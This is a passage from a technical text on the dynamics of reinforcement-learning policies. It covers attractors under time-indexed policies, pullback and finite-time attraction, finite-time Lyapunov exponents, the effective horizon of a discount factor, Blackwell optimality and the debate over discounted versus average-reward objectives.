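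Young and Pugeault classify an attractor as chaotic if the largest exponent is positive and the sum of all the exponents is negative. A negative sum shows that volumes shrink, but trajectories can still be unbounded. For example, the map x′ = 2x, y′ = 0.1y meets both conditions, yet x grows without bound from any nonzero start. The walker's joints and the ground limit its posture, so a bounded attractor is plausible for the posture variables. But the state also includes horizontal position, which grows for as long as the walker moves forwards. The exponents were calculated over 1,000 steps, so applying them to an agent that runs indefinitely is an extrapolation.

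## Attraction when the policy depends on time

The definitions for a stationary policy rely on applying one map repeatedly, but an agent with a time-indexed policy uses each of its T maps only once. If F_k takes the state with k steps left to the state with k − 1 steps left, an episode that starts at x ends at F₁(F₂(…F_T(x)…)). F₁ may move a state that F₅ leaves fixed. The episode also ends after F₁, so nothing can converge as time goes to infinity. Mathematicians have extended attraction to nonautonomous systems, whose rules change with time, and each extension gives a different answer for an agent with a deadline.

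### Putting the clock in the state

A single fixed map takes the pair (x, k) to (F_k(x), k − 1), so the definitions for stationary policies apply to these pairs. But k falls at every step, so no pair with k ≥ 1 can be a fixed point or part of a cycle. If we follow Pardo and colleagues and put one terminal state after the last step, every trajectory reaches that state within T steps and stays there. The terminal state is then the only attractor, and its basin is the whole space. This is true of every agent, including the hopping robot both before and after training, so we learn from it only that episodes end.

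We could instead keep the final states distinct by letting each (x, 0) map to itself, which makes every final state a fixed point. If some final states count as success, then for each k, the pairs (x, k) that lead to them form a finite-horizon success set. This set is useful, but it describes where the agent is at the deadline, not convergence toward a state or set. In the scalar control example, two final states that are 0.01 apart stay 0.01 apart forever.

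Newman, Lucas and Stefanovska (2018), in *Limitations of the asymptotic approach to dynamics*, object to adding a clock to the state when the clock counts upwards without end. Every trajectory of the enlarged system goes to infinity, so the system has no fixed points, cycles or other bounded invariant sets. They add that a change of coordinates can turn any such system into any other with the same number of state variables. For example, x′ = 2x and x′ = 0.5x become identical if each state is relabelled by the value its trajectory had at time zero. The label is x/2ᵗ under doubling and 2ᵗx under halving, and in both cases it stays constant while the clock advances. Yet zero repels nearby states in the first system and attracts them in the second.

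The trouble arises when the clock never returns to an earlier reading, as in a countdown to a deadline that nothing restarts. A heating controller that follows the hour of the day uses a clock with only 24 readings, so a pair such as 18 degrees at 7 a.m. can recur every day, and a whole daily cycle can attract nearby states. Zelik describes a general version, in which the state includes whatever drives the time dependence. In suitable cases the enlarged system has a uniform attractor, a fixed set that trajectories approach at the same rate whenever they start.

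### Joining episodes with resets

During training, when an episode ends, the software draws a new starting state and sets k back to T, so the combined process can run forever. Huang Bojun (2020) proves in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that for every finite-horizon task and any policy, this process has a unique steady state, meaning a single long-run distribution of the agent's inputs. Without resets, an agent may have several recurrent classes and so several possible long-run distributions.

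The steady state is unique because every episode ends and the next one always starts from the same distribution, so the process can't divide into parts that never communicate. The long-run share of time spent in a state is the expected number of visits to it per episode divided by the expected episode length. If every episode has exactly T steps, these shares converge, but the distribution at a particular step does not, because the step number determines k. Huang Bojun proposes perturbing the process to speed up convergence, and uses the steady state to collect training data for policy-gradient methods.

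The steady state exists however bad the policy is. Suppose the scalar controller starts every five-step episode at x = 1. The five states in which it acts average about 0.34, so this is also its long-run average state. For a controller that never pushes, the five states are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which average 6.2. This controller also has a unique steady state, although without resets the state would grow without limit.

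In the Last Moment problem, the steady state and the long-run behaviour can share no states. The optimal agent chooses all its actions in state A, because it jumps to B only on the last step. Without a reset, it would then stay in B forever. The steady state describes the data a learning algorithm receives during training, and it depends on the reset distribution as much as on the policy.

An operator could also restart the clock without resetting the state. In the scalar control example, the five-step policy then multiplies the state by 0.154 in every cycle, so zero attracts every starting state. The three-step policy moves the state from 1 to 0.5, keeps it there for a step and returns it to 1, so every starting state repeats its own cycle. The two-step policy doubles the state in every cycle. Each policy is optimal for its own episode length, but only the five-step policy has an attractor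 when its clock restarts.

### Forward and pullback attraction

Other definitions keep track of time without adding it to the state. They need two times because, when the rule changes, the outcome depends on both when a trajectory started and how long it has run. The notation φ(t, s, x) denotes the state at time t of a trajectory that was at x at time s. The candidate attractor is a family of sets A(t), one for each time, such that the map at time t carries A(t) exactly onto A(t + 1).

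Huynh, Kloeden and Pötzsche (2022), in *Forward and pullback dynamics of nonautonomous integrodifference equations*, distinguish two kinds of attraction for systems in discrete time:

- forward attraction: fix the start s and let t go to infinity; the distance from φ(t, s, x) to A(t) goes to zero
- pullback attraction: fix the observation time t and let s go to minus infinity; the distance from φ(t, s, x) to A(t) goes to zero

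In both cases the convergence must be uniform over any bounded set of starting states. Under forward attraction, the trajectory approaches a target that may keep moving. Under pullback attraction, the target A(t) is fixed while we consider trajectories that started earlier and earlier. If the rule never changes, only the difference t − s matters and the two definitions are equivalent.

One of their examples, a population model, shows how the definitions can give different results. A population of size v becomes αv/(1 + v) in the next generation. If α is above 1, every positive population approaches α − 1, and if α is below 1, every population dies out. Huynh and colleagues let α change once, at time 0. Suppose it is 0.5 before then and 2 afterwards. A population that began long before time 0 has almost vanished by time 0, and each later generation can at most double it. At any fixed time,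 say t = 10, we can therefore make the population as small as we like by starting it early enough, so the pullback attractor is zero at every time. But every positive population, whenever it began, eventually approaches 1 instead of the pullback attractor.

There is no forward attractor over the whole time axis either. Since A(t) must map onto A(t + 1), every state in the family must have a history that extends back indefinitely. If we trace a positive population back from time 0, it more than doubles with each generation back, until it exceeds anything the model could have produced. The family can therefore contain only zero, which does not attract.

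Huynh and colleagues note that forward attractors often do not exist and need not be unique when they do. Under x′ = 0.5x, the trajectory 3, 1.5, 0.75, … is a forward attractor just as zero is, because the two approach each other. Bounded pullback attractors are unique, but they reflect the system's past. To describe the future, Huynh and colleagues also use forward limit sets, which contain the states that trajectories keep coming close to as time goes on. In the population example with these values, the limit set is the whole interval from 0 to 1, including the value 1, which the pullback attractor misses.

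### Ever longer horizons

We can apply these definitions to a finite-horizon policy ourselves by measuring time as the number of steps to go, k, which counts down to 0. Forward attraction has no meaning here because nothing comes after k = 0. Pullback attraction only requires earlier and earlier starts, which we get by lengthening the horizon T. Backward induction gives a rule for each k that does not depend on T.

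In the scalar control example, a trajectory that starts with n steps to go ends at its starting state times the product of the last n multipliers. This product is 2, 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.154 for n from 1 to 5, about 0.00125 for n = 10, and less than one ten-millionth for n = 20. It goes to zero as n grows. The same is true at every other value of k, because stopping earlier only removes a fixed number of factors. The pullback attractor is therefore zero at every k, even at the last step, where the map doubles the state, because one doubling cannot offset an unlimited number of earlier reductions.

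The attractor can also move as the deadline approaches. In Grüne's investment example, where an investment of x returns 5x^0.34, backward induction shows that the investor reinvests about 34% of the return when the end is far away, 25% with two periods to go and nothing with one. If we start from any positive investment and let the horizon grow, the investment with a given number of periods to go approaches these values:

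| Periods to go | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pullback attractor | 2.23 | 2.21 | 2.17 | 2.04 | 1.62 | 0 |

For larger numbers of periods, the attractor stays close to 2.234, the best constant investment, so it contains both the turnpike and the departure from it. Similarly, in the Last Moment problem, long-horizon trajectories that start in A are in A at every k ≥ 1 and in B at k = 0.

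A single fixed T isn't enough to define the limit. An agent trained on 300-step episodes has no rule for k = 301, and its existing rules don't restrict what that rule would be. For example, we can put infinitely many earlier rules before the five optimal rules of the scalar controller. If each earlier rule halves the state, the pullback attractor is zero, but if each doubles it, there is no pullback attractor. The two systems are identical throughout every five-step episode, so observing those episodes can't distinguish them.

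In *Attractivity and Bifurcation for Nonautonomous Dynamical Systems*, Rasmussen (2006) calls pullback attractors "past attractors", which makes their dependence on the past explicit. He observes that if two systems have the same rules up to some time, their past attractors correspond up to that time, whatever happens later. A finite-horizon agent's attractor therefore depends on its rules for times long before the deadline, and the agent may never have learned any rules for those times.

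Training more agents on longer episodes may not produce one system of rules, because agents trained separately for 300 and 600 steps may learn different rules for the same k. The pullback attractor is therefore a property of the sequence of optimal policies for all horizons. We can attribute it to a trained agent only if we assume that the agent follows those policies closely enough.

### Attraction over a fixed interval

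Berger, Doan and Siegmund (2008), in *Nonautonomous Finite-Time Dynamics*, face a similar problem with ocean currents that satellites have measured only over a limited period. They point out that the rules before, during and after that period may be unrelated, in which case we can learn little about the period itself from the long-run behaviour. In one of their examples, two vortices circle each other and merge. The flow at the centre changes its character during the merger, and a theory that covers only infinite time cannot describe that change.

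Rasmussen's definition of finite-time attraction compares only the beginning and the end of an interval. Suppose the system runs for T steps from every state within a small distance η of a trajectory's starting point. The trajectory is a finite-time attractor for that interval if the greatest distance between these states and the trajectory at the end, divided by η, stays below 1 as η shrinks to zero. It is a finite-time repeller if distances grow in every direction, so that even the smallest ratio of final to initial distance is above 1.

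The finite-time Lyapunov exponent expresses the same comparison as a rate. It is (1/T) ln M, where M is the largest factor by which the T steps stretch a very small deviation from the trajectory. For smooth maps, a trajectory is a finite-time attractor exactly when this exponent is negative. Over whole episodes, the optimal scalar controller gives these results:

| Episode length T | Distance from zero multiplied by | Zero is a finite-time | Exponent |
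|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | repeller | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2 | repeller | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1 | neither | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | attractor | −0.23 |
| 5 | 0.154 | attractor | −0.37 |

As T grows, the exponent approaches ln 0.382, about −0.96, which is the rate at which the early rule alone would reduce the distance. For T = 3, the time-indexed policy has a lower cost than the best constant gain but leaves the distance unchanged, while the constant gain reduces it to about 0.064 of its starting value.

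Whether a point is an attractor or a repeller also depends on the interval. In a five-step episode, the first three steps multiply the distance from zero by 0.077 and the last two double it. Zero is therefore an attractor over the first three steps and over the whole episode, but a repeller over the last two.

More seriously, finite-time attractors are not unique. The scalar controller multiplies the gap between any two trajectories by the same factor, so over five steps the trajectory that starts at 1,000 and ends at about 154 is as much an attractor as the one that stays at zero. Rasmussen warns that every neighbourhood of a finite-time attractor may contain another one. The definition identifies trajectories along which small errors shrink, which is useful for judging whether an agent will recover from a disturbance before the deadline, but it does not identify a single state that the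 agent tends towards.

Rasmussen also defines a radius of attraction, which partly replaces the basin. It is the largest distance η such that, for every distance d below η, all states that start within d of the trajectory end closer to it than d. For the map x′ = 2x/(1 + x²), the radius around the fixed point 1 is 1 for any number of steps, because the state 0 lies at distance 1 and never moves. But the radius is the same in both directions, so it leaves out the states above 2, which also converge to 1.

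### The choice of units

Finite-time attraction also depends on how we measure distance. Suppose that x is a robot's distance from a target in metres, y is its speed in metres per second, and each step gives

x′ = 0.5x + 2y, y′ = 0.5y

Both variables go to zero from every starting point, since y halves at each step and x also halves once y is negligible. But a robot that starts at the target with a speed of 1 is 2 metres away after one step and still 2 metres away after two. If we measure total deviation as √(x² + y²), the largest possible ratio of final to initial deviation after one to five steps is 2.12, 2.03, 1.51, 1.004 and 0.63, respectively. Zero is therefore a finite-time attractor only for intervals of at least five steps.

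If we measure the speed in kilometres per hour, the robot moves as before, but y is 3.6 times as large and the first equation becomes x′ = 0.5x + 0.556y. One step then multiplies the deviation by at most 0.85, so zero is a finite-time attractor for every interval, including those of one to four steps, for which it was not one in the original unit.

Berger and colleagues explain why the usual definition of exponential stability does not depend on the choice of units. In discrete time, it requires the deviation after n steps to be at most K·rⁿ times the initial deviation, for some constant K and some r below 1. Changing the units changes K but not whether such a bound exists. However, K can be very large, so the deviation may grow for a long time before it shrinks. Setting K = 1 requires the deviation to shrink from the first step, but whether a system meets this requirement depends on the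 units. They therefore study a family of distance measures, each of which weights the state variables differently.

They also note that if the measure of distance may change with time, we can easily choose one that makes a given point look attracting or repelling. For example, with two steps to go, the scalar controller leaves the state where it is, but the remaining cost falls from 3x² to x². If we measured distance by the square root of the remaining cost, this step would count as attraction. A fixed change of units doesn't affect the scalar results above, because it multiplies the distances at the beginning and the end by the same number.

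Anyone reporting finite-time attraction therefore needs to state the interval and the distance measure. A natural distance measure for a robot would weight each variable by how much error in it the robot's task can tolerate.

### Finite-time exponents of trained policies

Nasir and Zenati used finite-time Lyapunov exponents to check trained policies for safety. To estimate the exponent at a state, they run the policy for a fixed number of steps from that state and from its neighbours, and compare the final distances between the trajectories with the initial ones. They look for ridges, which are lines of states with high exponents. Trajectories that start on opposite sides of a ridge end up far apart. Fluid dynamics researchers use such ridges to find boundaries between regions that do not mix. A safe policy steers the agent away from obstacles, so Nasir and Zenati expect it to have ridges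 around them.

They summarise this in a score called mean boundary repulsion, the average exponent over all the cells next to an obstacle. In a grid with a single wall, the score rose from 0.004 before training to 0.099 after 1,200 episodes. With a U-shaped obstacle, it rose from 0.010 to 0.091. But with scattered blocks it went from 0.085 to 0.081, so the score could not distinguish the trained policy from the untrained one. A high exponent shows only that paths from neighbouring starts separate. They may pass an obstacle on different sides, or one may get stuck against it while the other doesn't.

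On a grid, this method can detect separation but not attraction. Neighbouring starts are one cell apart and end either in the same cell or at least one cell apart, so the recorded exponent is never negative. If all the neighbours end in the same cell, the true exponent would be minus infinity, but the published algorithm records zero, the same value it records when their separation doesn't change. Nasir and Zenati locate attractors separately, with their peak measure.

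They also prove that if the exponent is at most σ throughout a convex region, two starts in the region a distance d apart will be at most e^(σT)·d apart after T steps. For a trained pendulum controller, they found a maximum exponent of 0.7158 over 20 steps within a region of radius 1.6 around the upright position, which allows the distance between two starts to grow by a factor of up to 1.65 million. Guaranteeing a final distance below 0.05 therefore requires an initial distance below 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is far too small to be useful in practice.

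Yet they found a single attractor for the pendulum, at the upright position, using their peak measure. A positive finite-time exponent does not rule out a common attractor, because trajectories from neighbouring starts can swing up along different paths, be far apart after 20 steps and still come to rest in the same place.

Nasir and Zenati treat only stationary policies, but neither the exponent nor the guarantee requires the same map at every step. For a time-indexed policy, we can apply F_T, F_{T−1}, …, F₁ in order and compare the end points in the same way. For the five-step scalar controller, the guarantee is exact, and an initial error of 0.1 shrinks to 0.0154.

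### The case against asymptotic notions

Newman and colleagues argue that purely asymptotic concepts can miss the behaviour that matters, even when they apply. They study the phase difference θ between two oscillators, where one drives the other and the driver's frequency slowly varies:

dθ/dt = −a sin θ + k + A·g(t)

Here k is larger than a, g(t) is the shape of the variation, and A is its size. If A is small, the right-hand side is always positive, so θ keeps going round the circle. Trajectories neither gather nor spread much, and the finite-time exponent is close to zero. If A is large enough, the right-hand side is zero at some angles for part of the time, and one of these angles is stable. Nearly all trajectories gather around this angle, follow it as it moves, and stay close together after it disappears.

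In one simulation, g is a smoothed random curve defined only for about 628,000 seconds, or roughly a week. The curve has no natural continuation, so asymptotic concepts do not apply, but the behavior still changes clearly at a threshold value of A. Below the threshold, 50 evenly spaced starting points end up spread around the circle with exponents near zero, while above it they end up close together with a shared negative exponent.

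In another simulation, Newman and colleagues made g a cosine, so the system can run forever and has an asymptotic Lyapunov exponent. Over 100 periods, with A large enough, they found negative exponents throughout the range of frequencies they tested. Existing theorems show that for any A, the asymptotic exponent is exactly zero at some frequencies arbitrarily close to zero. A zero exponent suggests that trajectories do not gather, but at these frequencies they do form a cluster, which then lands in a very small repelling region and disperses. This requires such precise tuning that it never appeared in the simulations.

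The theorems are correct, but someone who relied on them alone could wrongly conclude that slow variation does not stabilise the system. The example supports using finite-time measures alongside asymptotic ones, but it does not show that we can do without limits. Newman and colleagues' theorem on the gathering of trajectories requires the period T to be "sufficiently large", so the theorem, like a turnpike theorem, describes what happens as the horizon grows.

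Their finite-time exponent shows that the trajectories end up together, but it also leaves out where they would go after the end of the period, which an attractor would provide. For an agent, the exponent can show that the final state depends little on the starting state, but not what the agent would do if it kept running.

The explanation also relies on slow variation, which gives trajectories time to reach the stable angle before it moves far. A time-indexed policy with a turnpike hardly changes from one step to the next for most of a long episode, but it may change too quickly near the deadline. The scalar controller's multiplier rises from 0.4 to 2 over the last four steps, so for those steps we have to multiply out the actual maps.

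## The effective horizon of a discount factor

A time limit can force the best rule to change because the deadline comes closer with every step. A discount factor γ below 1 also makes the distant future matter less, but it sets no deadline. Researchers often summarise it by 1/(1 − γ), which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, but an agent with this discount factor may behave differently from one with a 100-step time limit. In the Last Moment problem, only one of them ever jumps.

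### Two derivations of 1/(1 − γ)

Discounting multiplies the first reward by 1, the second by γ, the third by γ² and so on. The total weight is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so S − γS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − γ). A discounted reward of 1 per step forever is therefore worth as much as an undiscounted reward of 1 per step for 1/(1 − γ) steps.

The number 1/(1 − γ) is also the expected length of a process that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. The process reaches step n with probability γ^(n−1), and these probabilities add up to its expected length. Since γ^(n−1) is also the discount on the reward at step n, every policy's expected undiscounted total until the process ends equals its expected discounted total if the process never ended. This requires the chance of ending to be the same in every state and after every action, so it would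 not describe a robot that is more likely to break when it runs fast.

Run lengths vary widely around this average. At γ = 0.99, about half the runs end within 69 steps. This is also the half-life, the delay that halves a reward's weight. The share of the total weight beyond step n is γⁿ, which at this γ is about 37% for n = 100 and 5% for n = 300. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes the effective horizon as proportional to the half-life. That is nearly true when γ is close to 1, where the half-life is about 0.69 times the effective horizon, but at γ = 0.5 it is 0.5 times the effective horizon (1 step compared with 2).

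### Why a random ending needs no clock

A process with a 1% chance of ending after each step has an expected length of 100 steps, the same as a process that always lasts 100 steps. After 99 steps, the fixed-length process has one step left. The other has a 37% chance of still running, and if it is, its expected remaining length is still 100 steps.

An agent in the second process therefore faces the same problem whenever it returns to a state, and an action that was best on one visit is best on every other. The equations show the same difference. With discounting, the optimal value satisfies

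V(x) = max over u of [ r(x, u) + γV(x′) ]

with the same function V on both sides, whereas backward induction needs a new one for each k.

An uncertain deadline guarantees a stationary best policy only if the chance of ending is the same at every step. A machine that wears out is more likely to fail in its tenth year than in its first, so the best way to run it may depend on its age, even though nobody knows when it will fail.

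### A discount factor and a time limit together

When training uses both, a time limit with k steps to go removes a share γᵏ of the weight that an endless process would have. For T = 1,000 this gives:

| γ | Effective horizon | Share missing at the first step | Steps on which more than 5% is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | below 10⁻⁴⁵ | the last 28 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.00004 | the last 298 |
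| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.37 | all 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.90 | all 1,000 |

When T is much longer than the effective horizon, the cut-off hardly affects the early steps, but it still affects those in the last few effective horizons. When the two are similar, the cut-off matters from the first step. When T is much shorter, the discount factor makes little difference. At γ = 0.9999 the last reward of the episode still has 90% of the weight of the first, so the agent is in effect maximising its undiscounted total over T steps.

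The share γᵏ also appears in the method that produced the durable hopping robot. Pardo and colleagues write the value of a state as the discounted reward up to the time limit plus γᵏ times the value of the state reached at that limit. The second term restores the missing weight on later rewards, provided the estimate of the final state's value is accurate.

The time limit can change the policy even when the missing share is small. In the choice between a lump sum of 10 now and an income of 1 at every later step, it changed the decision on the last 48 steps at γ = 0.91, because the two options were almost equally good. The effective horizon at that discount factor is only 11.

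A long episode does not make up for a short effective horizon either. At γ = 0.9, an agent in a 1,000-step episode takes the lump sum and earns an undiscounted total of 10, when the income would have earned 999. Researchers who train with discounting but report the undiscounted total can see a gap like this even when training works perfectly.

### The Last Moment problem without a limit

In the Last Moment problem, where a jump earns 1 and every later step costs 1, jumping immediately without a time limit is worth

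1 − γ − γ² − … = 1 − γ/(1 − γ) = (1 − 2γ)/(1 − γ)

This is positive if γ is below 1/2. Waiting n steps before jumping multiplies the gain by γⁿ, which makes it smaller, so the agent should jump at once. If γ is above 1/2, the gain is negative whenever the agent jumps, so it should stay in A forever. If γ is exactly 1/2, jumping and staying are equally good.

With an effective horizon of h, an immediate jump is worth 2 − h. With k steps to go and no discounting, it was worth 2 − k. The formulas match, but k falls to 1 by the end of the episode and h never changes. An agent with a 100-step limit and no discounting waits for 99 steps and then jumps, while an agent with γ = 0.99 and no limit never jumps, even though both start with the same expected number of steps ahead of them.

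Restoring the time limit brings back the jump. With two or more steps to go, the return from jumping now minus the return from jumping one step later is 1 − 2γ, whatever the length of the episode. This difference is negative when γ is above 1/2, so the agent waits until the last step and then jumps, as it did without discounting, even when T is a thousand times the effective horizon.

### Other meanings of the term

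Jiang and colleagues (2015) studied agents that plan with a model estimated from limited data. Such an agent can score higher by planning with a smaller discount factor than the one that defines its score, because it exploits more of the model's errors when it plans further ahead. The effective planning horizon in this sense depends on the model's accuracy.

*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses "effective horizon" for a measure of how hard an environment is. Roughly, it is the number of steps an agent must search ahead to find the best action if it evaluates what comes after those steps by acting at random. Two tasks with the same γ can therefore have very different effective horizons. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines an "η-effective horizon", which depends on a chosen tolerance η as well as on the discount factor.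 If η is the share of the total discount weight that we are willing to ignore, then η = 5% and γ = 0.99 give a horizon of 299 steps, about three times 1/(1 − γ).

### Blackwell optimality

In the lump-sum example, the best choice changes at γ = 10/11 and never again as γ rises towards 1. In the Last Moment problem, the only change is at 1/2. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor from some value up to, but not including, 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has such a policy.

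Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, outline a proof that the ranking of deterministic stationary policies stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. For a fixed policy and starting state, the discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, there is a last value of γ at which any two of them can change places, and the ranking is fixed beyond it. The same reasoning divides the range of γ into finitely many intervals, with a single stationary policy optimal throughout each. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates this result and extends Blackwell's idea to risk-sensitive controllers.

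Every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible average reward, but some policies with that average are not Blackwell optimal. For example, an agent that passes up a one-off bonus of 10 before settling into the best routine has the same average reward as one that collects it, but only the second can be Blackwell optimal.

The theorem can fail with infinitely many states and actions. In the scalar control example, the best gain rises continuously with γ, so no single rule is optimal over any range of discount factors.

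### How close to 1 is close enough

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. It can be larger than the value from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In their example, an agent chooses once among three actions:

- the first earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards
- the second earns 0, then 6, then −8, and is worth 6γ − 8γ²
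- the third earns 0, then 8/3, then −16/9, and is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ²

The second action is best when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. The first is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards, but the third ties with it at 3/4. Solving the problem at γ = 3/4 might therefore return the third action, which is not Blackwell optimal, so the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4, not 1/2.

The first action is optimal at low values of γ, stops being optimal as γ rises, and becomes optimal again at still higher values. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that two policies can alternate in this way any number of times, at any chosen values of γ. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another example, in which an agent should go left for very small and very large γ and right for values in between. So the optimal policy may change at γ = 0.999 even if it is the same at 0.9 and 0.99.

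A guaranteed threshold would avoid this guesswork. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive one from the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the transition probabilities, using a theorem about how close together two roots of a polynomial can be. Their bound requires no assumptions about how the states are connected, but it can be far stricter than necessary. For the two-state Last Moment problem, it guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy only at an effective horizon of about 26 million steps, although any horizon above 2 is enough.

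*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reduces the guarantee for this problem to 13 steps. It compares only policies that differ in a single state, which gives polynomials with lower degrees and smaller coefficients. This is enough because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in one state.

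Some problems require a very long effective horizon. In a construction from Allamigeon and colleagues, translated here into rewards, an agent can wait for a reward of 0 or attempt a climb for a reward of −1. Each stage of the climb succeeds with probability 1/M, and any failure returns the agent to the start. At the top, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With 21 states and M = 2, it needs 20 successes in a row to reach the top, which takes about a million attempts on average. Climbing gives the best long-run average reward, but a discounted agent attempts it only if its effective horizon is more than a million steps. Each additional state roughly doubles the required horizon.

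An agent with γ = 0.99 would stay at the bottom of this climb, while a Blackwell-optimal agent would end up at the top. The choice of γ can thus determine the agent's final state, even without training error. Whether a discounted optimal policy makes the closed loop stable is a separate question.

### The dispute over discounting

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* against discounting in continuing tasks, where an agent runs indefinitely without returning to a starting state. Their argument concerns function approximation, which uses a network or other compact formula that cannot represent every policy.

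Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. Such a policy exists when every policy is available. If only some are available, one may be better than another in some states and worse in others, and the definition then gives no way to choose between them.

Suppose that a process alternates between states X and Y, and that the network cannot tell them apart. Action a earns 1 in X and nothing in Y, while action b earns nothing in X and 1.05 in Y. At γ = 0.9 the values of always taking one action are:

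| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| always a | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.5 |
| always b | 4.97 | 5.53 | 0.525 |

Starting from X, a is better, and starting from Y, b is better. Choosing at random gives values in between, so no available policy is best from both states.

We could weight the states and maximise the weighted value. Naik and colleagues accept that this gives a proper objective but object to weighting by where the agent started, since a long-lived agent may never return there. If we instead weight each state by the share of time the agent spends in it, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. Here each state gets half the time, so the weighted values are 5 and 5.25, and multiplying them by 1 − γ gives the average rewards. This relation holds for every γ because an agent whose state follows its long-run distribution has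 the same expected reward at every step. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend maximising the average reward directly.

Naik and colleagues warn that ordinary discounted algorithms don't do this automatically. In their example, going left earns 1 immediately and going right earns 2 after five steps. If both routes take five steps and the 2 arrives on the fifth, going right doubles the average reward, but a discounted agent prefers it only if γ is above about 0.84. Raising γ towards 1 would eventually give a Blackwell-optimal policy when all policies are available, but Naik and colleagues reply that nobody knows in advance how high γ must be, and that most algorithms become less stable as it approaches 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats the objection to discounting, but notes that raising γ works well when the gap between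 the best action and the others is large.

The title of Naik and colleagues' paper overstates their case. Discounting defines an optimisation problem once someone fixes a distribution of starting states, and in some tasks this distribution is part of the problem. If a machine starts in a known state and has a constant chance of breaking down, its discounted value from that state is its expected lifetime reward. The objection is much stronger when γ only keeps the sums finite.

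Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, study a task with a natural starting distribution, though they were not writing in reply to Naik and colleagues. A language model receives a question, writes out its reasoning and earns 1 for a correct answer. Each token of reasoning, a short piece of text, multiplies that reward by γ. Averaging over questions gives one score for each policy, so a restricted set of policies can still have a best member. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell discount factor exists for any finite set of policies in this setting. When γ is close to 1, the score is approximately

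p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

where p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the successful attempts. Above the Blackwell discount factor, the best policy has the highest available accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful attempts.

A smaller γ can favour speed over accuracy. In one of their examples, a quick policy finishes at step 2 but may fail, while a slower one always succeeds at step 3 or 4. If the quick policy succeeds 90% of the time and the slower one is equally likely to finish at either step, the quick policy scores higher for any γ below about 0.93.

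In experiments by Ayoub and colleagues, discounting shortened Qwen2.5 7B's average response to grade-school mathematics problems from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91%. They selected the discount factor that gave the shortest responses without reducing training accuracy, so the result shows that a suitable value existed for this model and these problems. They also found that stronger discounting could reduce accuracy.

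The average-reward objective has its own difficulties. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that a policy's average reward can jump when the policy changes slightly. In the Last Moment problem without a time limit, an agent that never jumps averages 0, while one that jumps with probability one in a million at each step eventually enters B and averages −1. A restricted set of policies may also have no best member. Suppose that B instead gives a reward of 1 per step, and that a network's single output p is both the probability of leaving A at each step and the amount subtracted from each reward in B. Starting from A, the average is 1 − p for every p above zero but 0 at p = 0, so no p is best because a smaller positive p is always better. Naik and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the long-run share of time in each state does not depend on the starting state.

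## Whether a discounted optimal policy converges

In all the examples so far, a discounted problem with no time limit has a stationary optimal policy, so its closed loop has well-defined attractors. But the target, the state where the cost function is lowest, need not be one of them. Correcting an error adds to the cost now, while the benefits come later and are discounted. If γ is small enough, the optimal policy may let the state drift away from the target, even with a perfect model and no training error.

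### The scalar example with discounting

In the scalar control example, x′ = 2x + u with cost x² + u², the optimal discounted cost again has the form V(x) = Px². The formulas from backward induction carry over, with γP in place of the next step's P and the same P at every step. The best action is u = −2γPx/(1 + γP), the next state is 2x/(1 + γP), and P = 1 + 4γP/(1 + γP), or

γP² + (1 − 5γ)P − 1 = 0

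where P is the positive root. Zero attracts nearby states exactly when the multiplier 2/(1 + γP) is below 1, that is, when γP is above 1. Since γP grows with γ, there is a single threshold. Substituting P = 1/γ into the equation puts it at γ = 1/3.

| γ | Effective horizon | P | State multiplied by | Effect on nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.24 | 1.38 | zero repels them |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | they stay where they are |
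| 0.5 | 2 | 3.56 | 0.72 | zero attracts them |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | zero attracts them |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.16 | 0.42 | zero attracts them |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.23 | 0.39 | zero attracts them |

At γ = 0.2 the state grows by 38% per step, so the cost grows by 91%. But the weight on that cost falls by 80% per step, so the weighted costs shrink quickly and sum to only 2.24x².

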